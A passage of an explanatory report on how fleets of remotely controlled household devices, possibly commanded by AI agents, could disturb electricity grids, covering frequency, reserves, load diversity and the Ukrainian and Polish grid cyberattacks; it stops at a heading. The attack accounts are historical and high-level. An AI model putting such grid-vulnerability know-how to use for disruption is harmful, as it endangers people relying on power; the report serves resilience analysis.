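# Coordinated load changes on electricity grids: what attacks, accidents and simulations show about fleets of AI-controlled devices

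## How do aggregators control many electrical loads, and what would count as a precedent?

An electricity grid has to match supply with demand from one second to the next. For most of the industry's history, power stations did this by adjusting their output as customers' use changed. With demand response, customers do part of the adjusting. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a yearly staff survey from the US federal energy regulator, defines demand response as a change from customers' normal electricity use in response to a change in price, or to a payment for using less when wholesale prices are high or the supply is at risk.

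A single household can offer a few kilowatts, which is too little to matter to a grid operator. Aggregators are companies that sign up thousands of households and businesses, control their air conditioners, heaters, car chargers and batteries remotely, and offer the combined flexibility to the grid. The industry calls such a fleet a virtual power plant when a company runs it as if it were one power station.

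The arrangement is useful because one command can control many devices, but this also means that a mistaken or malicious command could add or remove a large amount of demand at once. Engineers call any device that draws power a load, and a simultaneous change in many of them a coordinated load change. People cite a mix of cyberattacks, equipment faults and computer simulations when they debate whether such a change could destabilise a grid and whether it matters that an AI system gives the command. Much of the disagreement comes from drawing stronger conclusions from one kind of evidence than it can support.

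### One evening in California

On 9 September 2026, extreme heat pushed demand on California's grid to 50,335 megawatts, about 3% below the all-time record (Governor's office, *California Grid Meets Highest Power Demand in Four Years Without Emergency Measures*, 2026). That evening Tesla and Sunrun, a company that installs and operates home solar panels and batteries, discharged about 140,000 home batteries over three hours. Their output peaked at more than 580 megawatts (Bonner, *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave*, 2026). That is roughly 4 kilowatts per battery and a little over 1% of the day's peak demand.

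The sequence began a day earlier, in the market where California's grid operator sets a price for each hour of the following day. Under one state programme, Demand Side Grid Support, a day-ahead price above $200 per megawatt-hour triggers an event. The utility PG&E separately called on batteries in its own territory under a second programme. Sunrun and Tesla then dispatched the batteries, whose owners had agreed to this when they enrolled and are paid for the power they share. The next evening another utility, Southern California Edison, asked for three hours of help and got more than 140 megawatts.

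The devices used on those evenings were batteries, but others can be controlled in a similar way. The California Energy Commission also lists smart thermostats, electric water heaters, car chargers and smart electrical panels as eligible for one branch of its programme. A command to a thermostat raises the temperature at which the air conditioner starts, and a command to a charger delays or slows the car's charging. A water heater can stay off for a while because its tank holds heat. The programme's emergency branch responds to a formal alert from the grid operator that power is running short, rather than to a price.

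### Commands and prices

The California case was direct control, in which a company sends a command and the device carries it out. Under price response, a utility or market instead publishes a price, and customers, or devices acting for them, respond to it. For 2023, FERC separately counted about 10.6 million US customers in retail demand response programmes, which include direct control, and 18.2 million on some form of time-varying price. The second figure overstates how many devices react automatically, because it includes people who pay more in the early evening and decide for themselves whether to run the dishwasher later.

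The two forms can mix. A price triggered part of the September event, but the aggregators still issued the commands, so each could in principle have stopped its own fleet. Pure price response has no such point of control. Thousands of devices with different owners can change their load together because they respond to the same price and follow similar rules, without anyone intending it and possibly without anyone knowing how many devices there are. A study of coordinated load changes therefore has to cover shared signals as well as companies that control many devices.

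### Who can switch a device

Actuator access is the ability to change a physical device's state, by switching it or altering its setpoint. Someone with actuator access to 10,000 batteries can move megawatts by ordering them to discharge. Reading the batteries' charge levels requires only data access, and reveals something about their owners' habits.

Utilities have controlled their own equipment remotely for decades through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the systems that control-room staff use to monitor and switch equipment. An operator can open a circuit breaker in a substation many miles away and cut power to everyone it supplies. Household devices are usually outside that system and receive commands over ordinary internet connections, through the servers of companies that may have no control room and no duty to run a grid. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations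 from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that most work on grid security concerns attacks on the utility's side, and that the threat from customers' appliances has received little attention.

Up to four parties may have actuator access to the same device. The owner can operate it by hand, and demand response schemes are normally meant to let the owner override a command. The manufacturer keeps a connection for monitoring the device and updating its built-in software. Lakshminarayana and colleagues show this connection as separate from the demand response link. An aggregator sends commands under a contract with the owner. A utility may command devices itself through its own programme or ask an aggregator to do so.

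In practice the roles overlap. Bonner reports that Sunrun owned and operated more than half of the roughly 110,000 Tesla batteries in the September event, so the "owner" with a say over those batteries was a company. The manufacturer was also helping to coordinate the event. The division of roles is also disputed. In August 2026 Nevada's regulators cleared the way for the utility NV Energy to pay customers for flexibility, but limited the part that outside aggregators could play, according to Utility Dive's *Virtual Power Plants*. Solar and clean-energy groups had wanted customers to be able to assign their payments to aggregators and manufacturers, and NV Energy had resisted. Although the dispute was about money and competition, rules of this kind help determine how many companies can control a region's devices and how large a share each can control.

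An AI agent, which here means a system built on a language model or another learned model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, could act for any of the four. California's price trigger is not an AI agent, because people chose the $200 threshold and the program only starts an event when the price rises above it. An AI agent might instead be given the aim of keeping homes cool at the lowest cost, and would work out which devices to switch, when and by how much, within the limits set by its operator. Actuator access, meaning the ability to switch devices, is separate from intelligence. A mediocre agent with permission to send commands through an aggregator's software can control the same devices as an employee at the same console, while a more capable agent that only forecasts demand cannot switch any.

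### How large the fleets are

Some published fleet sizes refer to enrolled capacity, the change in load a fleet could deliver if every participant responded, while others refer to dispatched capacity, the change it delivered on a given day. Enrolled capacity is nearly always larger, which makes it more attractive for publicity.

The research firm Wood Mackenzie put enrolled virtual power plant capacity in North America at 37.5 gigawatts in 2025, up from 33 gigawatts a year earlier, while the number of company deployments rose from 1,459 to 1,940, according to Energy-Storage.News' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024* (2025). Most of this capacity is not in people's homes. The American Public Power Association, summarising the same study, gives residential customers 10.2% of the part that takes part in wholesale markets. FERC, using a different count, reports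 33,272 megawatts of demand response enrolled in the seven US wholesale markets in 2024, equal to about 6.5% of their peak demand. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

In October 2026 Google agreed to a 1-gigawatt deal with the aggregator Voltus. Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) equates this to nearly 3% of the existing North American total. The capacity is planned and has not yet been enrolled or dispatched.

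California allows a closer comparison. Its Demand Side Grid Support programme had enrolled more than 448,000 participants by 30 November 2025, with an estimated capacity of more than 1 gigawatt, according to the California Energy Commission. Actual dispatches have been smaller but are growing. In a test from 7 to 9 pm on 29 July 2025, home batteries delivered an average of 539 megawatts, which Brattle, a consultancy, put at about 1.9% of the grid's peak demand net of wind and solar output. The September 2026 event reached 580 megawatts. *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla and Sunrun dispatched 745 megawatts on 6 October 2026, a new record.

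The largest recent dispatch in FERC's survey came from PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States. PJM had 8,526 megawatts of demand response registered in 2024. During a heatwave in June 2025, when demand reached about 162,000 megawatts, it used demand response to lower its peaks by more than 4,000 megawatts. An operator need not call on all its registered capacity, so the smaller reduction doesn't mean that half of it failed. Some participants do register more than they can deliver, though. In July 2025 FERC accepted new rules from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, meant to stop payments for overstated or non-existent reductions. Participants there must now supply meter data to show that they responded.

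Another weakness of enrolment totals as a measure of what one command could do is that they combine batteries that react automatically with factories whose staff may shut down a production line by hand after receiving a notice. Industrial customers made up 45% of the potential savings in US retail programmes in 2023, and households 32%. The amount dispatched from a battery fleet is therefore better evidence of what can be controlled remotely than an enrolment total many times larger.

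### The three-part test

Suppose someone points to an incident and calls it a precedent for a blackout caused by commanded devices. Three questions sort out what it is a precedent for:

1. **Command.** Can one party, or one shared cause, change many devices at once?
2. **Disturbance.** Does their joint change upset the grid, for instance by moving its frequency outside normal limits?
3. **Spread.** Does the disturbance disconnect other equipment or customers, and do those disconnections cause more, in what engineers call a cascading failure?

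Evening events in California show that aggregators can control many batteries at once. The 2025 test is especially clear evidence. Brattle (2025) used five-minute measurements supplied by Sunrun and Tesla, and found fairly steady output throughout the event with no sign of batteries dropping out. But the fleet was helping the grid, so the data don't show what the grid would have done if the same batteries had changed their output in an unhelpful direction.

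Very large joint changes can also pass without trouble. On 5 April 2020 the Indian government asked citizens to switch off their electric lights as a gesture of solidarity during the pandemic, and national demand fell by 31 gigawatts, more than forty times California's record battery dispatch. Britain sees smaller jumps when television audiences put the kettle on. After England beat Germany at football in the Euro 2020 tournament, demand rose by around 1.6 gigawatts. Lakshminarayana and colleagues, who recount both cases, say neither caused a crisis because forecasters saw the change coming and operators had balancing plant, such as pumped-storage hydroelectric stations, ready. The researchers warn that a cyberattack would come without notice. In deciding what counts as a precedent, it therefore matters a great deal whether anyone expected the change, as well as how large it was.

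Coordinated load changes can also help keep a disturbance from spreading. On 11 August 2025, PJM lost a substation in the Baltimore area and faced having to disconnect up to 1,200 megawatts of customer load. According to PJM's account, relayed by FERC, demand response and a deliberate voltage reduction limited the loss of load to 20 megawatts for 28 minutes. Demand response programmes contributed 230 megawatts of relief. Estimates of the danger from fleets of controlled devices should also count this benefit.

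Conversely, a successful attack that blacks out a district by opening breakers through SCADA is no evidence that anyone can command a fleet of thermostats, because the intruder doesn't need to control any. A simulation that starts with an attacker in control of a given share of heaters may show a good deal about disturbance and spread, but not whether an attacker could command those heaters. A case can legitimately combine several sources, one for each question, provided that the fleet someone can command resembles, in size and speed, the one that disrupted the grid in the model.

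Accidents belong in the evidence because a grid reacts to a change in load whether or not anyone intended it. Lakshminarayana and colleagues therefore consider three causes together: an attack, consumers acting together in an unexpected way, and devices responding together because of a wrong setting, a coding error or an outside signal. They knew of no cyberattack that had changed demand by even several megawatts. Because there is so little evidence from attacks, an unplanned event on a real grid with real protective equipment can be more informative than another hypothetical intrusion.

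Accidents are an imperfect guide to what a deliberate attack could do. Nobody chooses when or where an accident happens, so a deliberate act could do more harm than a mild accident did. A severe accident, in turn, does not show that an outsider could have gained control. The first limit still applies to AI agents, but the second matters less, because an agent whose operator has already given it permission to send settings can send a bad one to an entire fleet without breaking in.

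## What happens to a grid when many loads change together?

The effect of a bad setting sent to a whole fleet would depend on how much the fleet's power use changed, how fast it changed, and how much reserve power the grid had at the time. Grid engineers know a good deal about this because large power stations sometimes fail without warning, which leaves the same gap between supply and demand as a sudden jump in consumption.

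### Frequency and stored energy

A grid's wires store no electricity, so power stations must produce it as customers use it. In a conventional power station the generator has a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on a grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. The frequency is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the rotors' motion supplies the missing power, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

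Inertia is the energy stored in these spinning machines, which slows any change in frequency. Engineers measure it in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), where 1 GW·s is enough to supply one gigawatt for one second. Just after a sudden imbalance, and before anything else reacts, the frequency changes at this rate:

rate of change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × Ek)

Here f0 is the grid's normal frequency in hertz, ΔP is the gap between supply and demand in gigawatts, and Ek is the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds. The result is in hertz per second.

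In a hypothetical example, a power station supplying 1 GW fails on a 50 Hz grid with 150 GW·s of energy stored in its spinning rotors. The frequency begins to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 150), or about 0.17 Hz per second. The formula includes the 2 because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed. In the first second, the rotors lose 1 GW·s, which is about 0.67% of their energy but only about 0.33% of their speed. If the grid stored only 75 GW·s, the frequency would fall twice as fast, at 0.33 Hz per second.

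A 1 GW jump in load has almost the same effect as losing a power station that supplies 1 GW. The effect is slightly smaller because a failed power station also removes the energy stored in its spinning rotor. On the Nordic grid, which joins Sweden, Norway, Finland and eastern Denmark, a large failure can remove about 15 GW·s of this stored energy, according to *Requirements for minimum inertia in the Nordic power system* (2025), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

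The formula treats a whole grid as one rotor, but *Future system inertia*, a joint study by the Nordic grid operators (Ørum, Kuivaniemi and colleagues), shows that frequency in southern Finland and southern Norway can differ noticeably in the first seconds after a fault. This makes it risky to use the formula to infer stored energy from a measured fall in frequency. Sweden's grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, did so in its 2013 report on wind power, *Integrering av vindkraft*, for the loss of a 1,050-megawatt nuclear reactor in November 2010. The report's figures imply about 400 GW·s, but Ørum and colleagues later put the highest level in Sweden, Finland and Norway between 2009 and 2015 at 275 GW·s.

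Stored energy helps to predict how far the frequency will move, though the size of the imbalance matters more. Across 69 Nordic disturbances from 2012 to 2014, Ørum and colleagues found that the size of the imbalance alone accounted for about 79% of the variation in how far the frequency moved. Dividing the imbalance by the stored energy raised this to 86%. On 14 later disturbances, predictions that included stored energy were off by 0.018 Hz on average, half the error of predictions based on the imbalance alone.

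Inertia also depends on which power stations are running. Modern wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and normally add none. According to ENTSO-E, the Nordic grid's stored energy ranged from 127 to 260 GW·s in 2023 and averaged 194 GW·s.

### The defences, in order

The Nordic grid's normal frequency range is 49.9 to 50.1 Hz. According to the Finnish grid operator Fingrid (2026), operators aim to keep the time outside this range to no more than 10,000 minutes a year, or just under 2% of the time, so small excursions are routine.

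Inertia acts first. It always responds and needs no signal, but it only slows the fall in frequency. In the invented case, the frequency would still fall to 49 Hz in six seconds if nothing else responded. Customers' motors help a little, because many draw less power as they slow down. Svenska kraftnät assumes that demand falls by about 1% for each hertz the frequency drops.

Fast reserves respond next. These are power stations, batteries and cables from other grids that change their output automatically when the frequency leaves its normal band. In the Nordic countries, hydroelectric stations provide most of this response by letting more water through their turbines. The main reserve for faults starts when the frequency falls below 49.9 Hz, and the rules Svenska kraftnät described in 2013 required half of it to be delivered within five seconds. When stored energy is low, operators also buy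 a faster reserve that must deliver in full in about a second.

Because it acts faster, the quick reserve can limit a frequency drop with fewer megawatts. ENTSO-E simulated the loss of 1,450 megawatts on a Nordic grid with only 100 GW·s of stored energy, lower than any level recorded from 2020 to 2024. About 300 megawatts of the quick reserve kept the frequency above 49 Hz, while an extra 600 megawatts of the ordinary fault reserve was not enough to do so.

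Slower reserves then take over to bring the frequency back to normal and free the fast reserves for the next fault. Some take over automatically within about five minutes, and others do so within about fifteen, when control-room staff call on them.

If the frequency keeps falling despite this, under-frequency load shedding begins. Relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers that the operator chose in advance, to reduce demand to what the remaining power stations can supply. The blocks exclude critical customers such as hospitals (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*). On the Nordic grid, relays disconnect the first block at 48.8 Hz.

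In the last stage, the frequency becomes so extreme that power stations disconnect to protect their machinery. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) gives the limits for large stations as 47.5 Hz and 52 Hz. Below the lower limit, each station that disconnects makes the power shortage worse, and the whole grid can collapse. Restarting it from a total shutdown, known as a black start, can take days.

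Load shedding disconnects some customers to stop a failure from spreading, so the term should not be used interchangeably with "blackout", even though both leave people without power. Under the three-part test, a load change that triggered load shedding would have disturbed the grid and cut people off, but it would not have caused a cascade unless those disconnections led to more.

Too much supply is also a problem. In June 2014 a cable from Norway to the Netherlands tripped and the Nordic grid lost 700 megawatts of exports, which has the same effect as losing that much demand. The frequency rose to 50.35 Hz. Arvidsson, Benjaminsson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of over-frequency events on Nordic NPPs*, judged the region's nuclear plants generally robust to such rises but found that extreme rises could exceed what the plants can handle.

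### How much the reserves are built to cover

Operators size their reserves by the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any single large component. For the Nordic grid, the largest such loss is Oskarshamn 3, a Swedish nuclear reactor, at up to 1,450 megawatts. The grid's frequency must stay at or above 49 Hz after that loss. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor is bigger, at about 1,600 megawatts, but whenever it trips, an automatic scheme makes a coordinated load cut of 300 megawatts, so the shortfall is never more than 1,300 megawatts.

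Each battery or heater in a household fleet is far too small to count as a component under the rule, which assumes that they will not all change at once. If a single command can change them all, though, the fleet behaves like one large machine, and its combined size should be compared with the loss that the reserves are meant to cover. The record dispatch by Tesla and Sunrun was 745 megawatts, about half the Nordic figure.

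### Overloaded lines and voltage

A grid can fail even when supply matches demand, because each line can carry only so much power. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each carrying 400 megawatts and able to carry 600. If one fails, the other two carry 600 each, which is just within their limit, so the arrangement meets the N-1 rule. If demand rises until each line carries 500 megawatts, none is overloaded, but the failure of one would force the other two to carry 750 each. Once protective equipment disconnected one of those, the last line would have to carry all 1,500 megawatts and would be disconnected too.

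Huang and colleagues describe relays that disconnect an overloaded line quickly when the overload is severe but wait longer when it is mild. That delay can give operators time to reroute power or change the output of power stations. If enough lines are disconnected, a grid can split into islands, each of which has to balance its own supply and demand.

Frequency may drop only slightly even when a grid's lines are overloaded, and reserves elsewhere on the grid are of limited use if the lines that would carry their power are full. In Sweden on 8 June 2026, Svenska kraftnät had switched off a north-south transmission line because people were climbing one of its towers, and a separate fault cut 500 megawatts of imports from Poland. The frequency dipped only to 49.80 Hz, but the operator used every manual reserve offered in the southern half of the country, started four gas turbines, and sent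 more power to Finland to relieve overloaded lines, according to Flex wiki's *Svk Driftstörningar 8 Juni 2026*, a summary of the operator's announcement.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through the wires, is also local. It tends to fall where demand is heavy and rise where demand suddenly disappears. Equipment works properly only within a certain voltage range. Generators and special equipment in substations push voltage back towards normal. If it stays too far out of range, relays disconnect power stations, lines or customers, and each disconnection changes the voltage for whatever remains connected. The most serious recent disturbance on the Nordic grid began this way.

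### What the Nordic grid has survived

In 2011 Oskarshamn 3 suddenly disconnected while producing 1,400 megawatts. Myrén and colleagues report that the frequency dropped to 49.36 Hz in about ten seconds and was back at 49.8 Hz within 25 seconds. The operator's 2013 review supports the main figures, listing 49.36 Hz after a loss of 1,400 megawatts as the lowest frequency since 2003 from a fault within the design limit. It also records a drop to about 49.24 Hz after a loss of 2,500 megawatts, well beyond that limit. The frequency stayed above the load-shedding threshold both times.

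The disturbance of 26 April 2023 is better documented and more instructive. At 06:40, during planned maintenance at the Hagby substation north of Stockholm, a switch was opened by mistake while carrying a current it was not designed to interrupt. This caused a short circuit. Protective equipment should have isolated it almost at once, but two unrelated faults in the controls left it connected for about seven seconds, according to Svenska kraftnät's *Driftstörningen den 26 april 2023* (2023).

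Voltage collapsed across the region. At one substation on the 400-kilovolt network, it fell to 183 kilovolts. After about a second, two reactors at the Forsmark nuclear plant disconnected because of the low voltage. The grid lost 2,130 megawatts of generation, which exceeded the N-1 limit of 1,400 megawatts at the time.

The grid then had 191 GW·s of stored energy, so the formula gives an initial fall of about 0.28 Hz per second. If nothing had reacted, the frequency would have dropped by more than 2 Hz in eight seconds. Instead, it reached its low of 49.3 Hz after about eight seconds and then recovered. Besides the ordinary reserves, cables from neighbouring grids supplied about 600 megawatts of emergency power, and standby plant, including gas turbines, supplied another 700 megawatts. Operators called on 2,431 megawatts of slower reserves and still had offers for about 7,600 more. The frequency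 settled above 49.9 Hz after about twelve minutes.

Svenska kraftnät concluded that the fall in frequency probably didn't interrupt anyone's supply. The low voltage did interrupt supply, disrupting trains, traffic lights, and radio and television broadcasts in the Stockholm area, though nobody was hurt. Frequency measurements alone would not have shown most of this harm.

The automatic response to the low voltage also caused the voltage to overshoot. While the short circuit lasted, equipment across the network switched 25 times to raise the voltage, with each device responding correctly to its own measurement. Those changes were still in place when the fault cleared, so the voltage rose to about 465 kilovolts for two seconds before further switching brought it down.

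This is good evidence that a large grid can absorb a sudden imbalance about 50% larger than the one its operators plan for, but weaker evidence that it always will. Svenska kraftnät called conditions that morning favourable, with the main transmission corridors in and out of the region at around 60% of their permitted flow and stored energy about average for the year. The low voltage also reduced customers' consumption just before the reactors disconnected, which probably made the fall in frequency smaller. A load change of the same size might not be partly offset in this way, and a small island grid would have far less stored energy.

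### Why loads usually cancel out

Millions of appliances switch on and off every minute, but the grid's frequency barely moves because they switch at different times for different reasons, and most of the changes cancel out. Engineers call this load diversity.

If 1,000 electric heaters each use 3 kilowatts when on and run a fifth of the time, an average of 200 are on at once, using 600 kilowatts. A single heater's use has a standard deviation (how far it typically strays from its average) of 3 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 1.2 kilowatts. If the heaters switch independently, the standard deviation of the total is 1.2 × √1,000, or about 38 kilowatts, so the total stays between roughly 525 and 675 kilowatts about 95% of the time.

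Now let the heaters be slightly alike. Perhaps they are in the same town and the same cold wind reaches all of them. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for perfect agreement. For n heaters, each with standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

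With a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 381 kilowatts, ten times the figure for independent heaters. The increase is so large because 1,000 heaters form almost half a million pairs, and each pair adds a little.

Adding more heaters smooths the total load far less when their loads are correlated. With 100,000 independent heaters, the standard deviation of the total falls to about 0.6% of the average load. With a correlation of 0.1 between heaters, it stays at about 63%, no matter how many more are added.

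A shared "on" signal removes diversity by making all 1,000 heaters run at once. They then draw 3,000 kilowatts, five times their average. An "off" signal can remove only the 600 kilowatts they were using. Whether switching on or off makes the bigger change depends on how much power the devices were already using, so a fleet's rated power is not the same as the change it can make.

The same statistics apply to wind power on the supply side. Svenska kraftnät found that the output of individual turbines is essentially uncorrelated from one second or minute to the next. It estimated that 7,000 megawatts of wind power would increase the reserve needed to smooth out everyday variations by only about 60 megawatts. Over longer periods, the turbines share the same weather, so their variations cancel less. Svenska kraftnät cites German figures in which total wind output changed by at most 6% of capacity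 in 10 to 15 minutes, but fell by as much as 40% in four hours. How well a fleet's variations cancel therefore depends on the length of time as well as on the devices.

### Rebound

If an aggregator turns off the 1,000 heaters for an hour, demand falls by 600 kilowatts and the houses get 600 kilowatt-hours less heat. By the end of the hour, most rooms are colder than their owners chose. When the aggregator lets the heaters run again, nearly all of them may switch on together to catch up. This surge in demand after a reduction is called the rebound.

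In the worst case, all 1,000 heaters run at once and use 2,400 kilowatts more than their normal average, an increase four times as large as the reduction during the previous hour. They make up the missing 600 kilowatt-hours in about 15 minutes. Because they all started together, they may then switch off at around the same time, and it can take several cycles for differences between houses to spread them out again.

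Real rebounds are usually milder. Houses lose less heat as they cool, so their heaters have slightly less to make up, and after a short interruption many rooms will still be warm enough not to need heating right away. Water tanks and well-insulated homes can go longer without heating. Car chargers have less flexibility, because a charger that pauses for an hour still has to fill the battery before the owner leaves for work. Home batteries that discharge during an evening peak also need recharging, but their software can delay this until solar power is plentiful.

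An aggregator that plans for the rebound can release its devices a few at a time. When devices respond only to price, nobody controls the order in which they start, and if thousands of chargers are all set to wait for the same cheap hour, they may start in its first minute.

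## What did the attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish grids do, and were they load attacks?

The best-known cyberattacks on electricity grids are the two that cut power in Ukraine, in December 2015 and December 2016, and a campaign against Polish energy companies in December 2025. Whether they are precedents for an attack through customers' devices depends on which equipment the intruders controlled and how the rest of the grid responded.

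### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies, which run the local networks between the high-voltage transmission grid and customers. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In 2021 the US government attributed the attacks to Russian state hackers.

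People operated the breakers. Company staff told the American investigators that several outsiders had done so remotely. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes employees watching cursors move across their own screens as substations shut down. The breakers responded to the attackers' commands as they would have to those of the companies' own operators.

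CISA based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence. Analysts at SANS, a security training organisation, saw some of that evidence. They were sceptical at first because companies that run industrial equipment often wrongly blame ordinary breakdowns on unrelated malicious software. But *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which they wrote with E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing security information, gave the claim of a cyberattack its highest credibility rating. It also described the outages as the first publicly acknowledged to have resulted from a cyberattack.

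Published counts of the affected substations differ, partly because the figure of 30 covers only one company. Kyivoblenergo told its customers that it had lost 30 substations and that 80,000 customers had no power. People sometimes quote the 30 alongside the 225,000 customers, as if both figures described the whole attack. In early 2016 E-ISAC had only a public count of "at least 27" for all three companies, which it judged to be probably too low. It must be, since the same analysis lists 30 for Kyivoblenergo alone. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives a total of over 50 for the three companies, which is therefore the better figure for the whole attack.

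The outage was serious for the companies, but E-ISAC rated its effect on the power system as low. Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered electricity at up to 73 megawatt-hours, about 0.015% of the country's daily consumption. That averages 24 megawatts over three hours, roughly a thirtieth of the 745 megawatts that California's home batteries delivered in October 2026. The loss was probably larger in the first minutes, since crews reconnected customers gradually, but even five times the average would have been only about 0.6% of Ukraine's typical demand of some 20,000 megawatts.

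Luck also limited the harm. Sobczak and Behr report that temperatures across much of the country were far above normal for December. Hospitals and important government buildings had backup generators, and many Ukrainians were used to power cuts.

### Restoring power by hand

The intruders had disabled equipment that the control rooms needed to close the breakers again, so the companies sent crews to the substations. The crews switched the equipment from automatic to manual operation and closed the breakers themselves. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all its customers by 18:56, less than three and a half hours after the attack began. According to SANS, the affected companies took three to six hours to restore power.

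Manual switching restored power because the attackers had mostly damaged the control systems. The power lines and breakers still worked, and the transmission grid could still supply the substations, so closing one breaker could reconnect thousands of customers. If a cascading failure had shut down the power stations, closing breakers would not have restored power until operators had restarted some of those stations.

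Recovering remote control took much longer. More than two months after the attack, the companies were still operating their substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A distribution network can run this way, but with less margin for error, because operators in the control room can see less of what is happening and someone has to travel to a substation to isolate a fault. SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand.

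E-ISAC advised other utilities to consider how many spare control devices they would need, arrange help from other companies in advance, and rehearse cutting off remote access during an attack. It also recommended plans to run the network in separate sections that crews could recover one at a time. All of this depends on a utility having enough trained people to send out who still know how to run the equipment without its usual software.

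Recovering a household fleet by sending people out would be far slower. The crews had to reach 50 substations for 225,000 customers, or about 4,500 customers per site. A visit to one of the home batteries in California's September 2026 event would recover control of only about 4 kilowatts. An aggregator would therefore have to regain control through its software or ask owners to operate their devices by hand. Owners are usually close to their devices, though, and a thermostat can generally keep controlling a room's temperature without an internet connection.

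### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, part of Kyiv and the surrounding area lost power for a little over an hour. The outage began at a single substation on the transmission grid. Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, said the lost power amounted to about a fifth of the city's consumption at that time of night, according to a BBC report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Some accounts say that a fifth of the city lost power, which isn't quite the same, because some districts use more electricity than others.

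This time software apparently opened the breakers. In 2017 the security company ESET published an analysis of a program that could operate substation equipment. MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness* reports that ESET's researchers would not say definitely that this program had caused the outage. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, has since treated the link as established.

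For understanding fleets of controlled devices, the use of software matters more than the length of the outage. In 2015 the attackers had to learn three companies' control systems and then operate the breakers themselves. Once someone has written a program to send the commands, nobody has to open each breaker individually, just as nobody at an aggregator has to switch each battery.

Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, later argued that the attackers meant the hour-long outage to prepare for a more damaging attack. They had also tried, but failed, to disable protective relays, which open breakers when current or voltage reaches a dangerous level. In his view, if the relays had been disabled, a fault could have damaged a substation's equipment once operators restored power.

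There is good evidence that the attackers tried to interfere with the relays, because researchers found the tool for it when they first analysed the software. Slowik inferred the attackers' purpose. Dragos presents his inference as the "most-likely intention", and SecurityWeek reports only that he "believes" the attackers hoped for wider outages and a destructive event. His explanation fits the sequence of the attack, but attackers who only wanted to make recovery harder might also have interfered with the relays. Even if Slowik is right about the aim, the attempt failed, so it is unclear whether the plan would have damaged anything.

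If Slowik is right, the attackers targeted the equipment that stops a local fault from spreading. The 2023 disturbance near Stockholm, in which a short circuit stayed connected for about seven seconds, shows how much can go wrong when protection fails, even by accident. The 2015 attack showed the value of fast manual restoration, but Slowik's reading implies that crews also need to know the protection works before they restore power to a substation.

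Attackers have continued to target Ukraine's grid. In April 2022 Ukrainian authorities announced that they had stopped an attack that used similar software.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. At the heat and power plant, the attackers tried to destroy data, but security software blocked them and customers kept their heating.

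At the farms, the damage cut communication with the companies that run the local distribution grids. Those companies could no longer control the sites remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. Breakers stay open or closed until something switches them, so losing contact with equipment does not by itself change the flow of electricity. After the 2015 attack, an analyst at SANS wrote that he had seen many utilities lose their SCADA systems for a while without any loss of power.

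CERT Polska judged that the attackers' access created a risk of interrupting generation at the farms. But it reported that losing the output of all 30 farms at once would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system during that period.

These wind and solar farms should count as one large component under the N-1 rule if a single attacker can disconnect them all, like a household fleet under a single command. The grid could have withstood losing the whole group under the conditions at the time, but it might not at other times, because the farms' output depends on the weather and the grid's reserves vary.

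Even if a farm keeps generating after it loses contact, the grid operator cannot remotely reduce its output when a line is overloaded. Similarly, if an aggregator lost contact with its batteries on a hot evening, homes would still have power, but the grid operator might not get the help it was counting on.

The attackers cut communication with the farms in Poland and stopped a generator. In January 2026, Poland's energy minister, Miłosz Motyka, called the attack the most powerful on the country's power system in years and said that it had been "successfully repelled" (Notes from Poland, 2026). The second statement was too generous, though CERT Polska did not disclose that the generator had been stopped until seven months later.

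CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a parallel attack on a smaller combined heat and power plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of electricity and heat. Operators responded quickly enough to limit this to a short outage, and customers did not lose their heat supply.

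The disclosure makes the campaign a more serious precedent for remote control, because the attackers affected the machinery itself at the smaller plant. Until August, they seemed to have damaged only computers and control equipment, without interrupting production. The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska found that a weakness behind the attack was common among Polish organisations with similar systems, and it published recommendations for correcting it.

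### The three-part test

The test separates the attackers' control over equipment from the effect on the wider grid:

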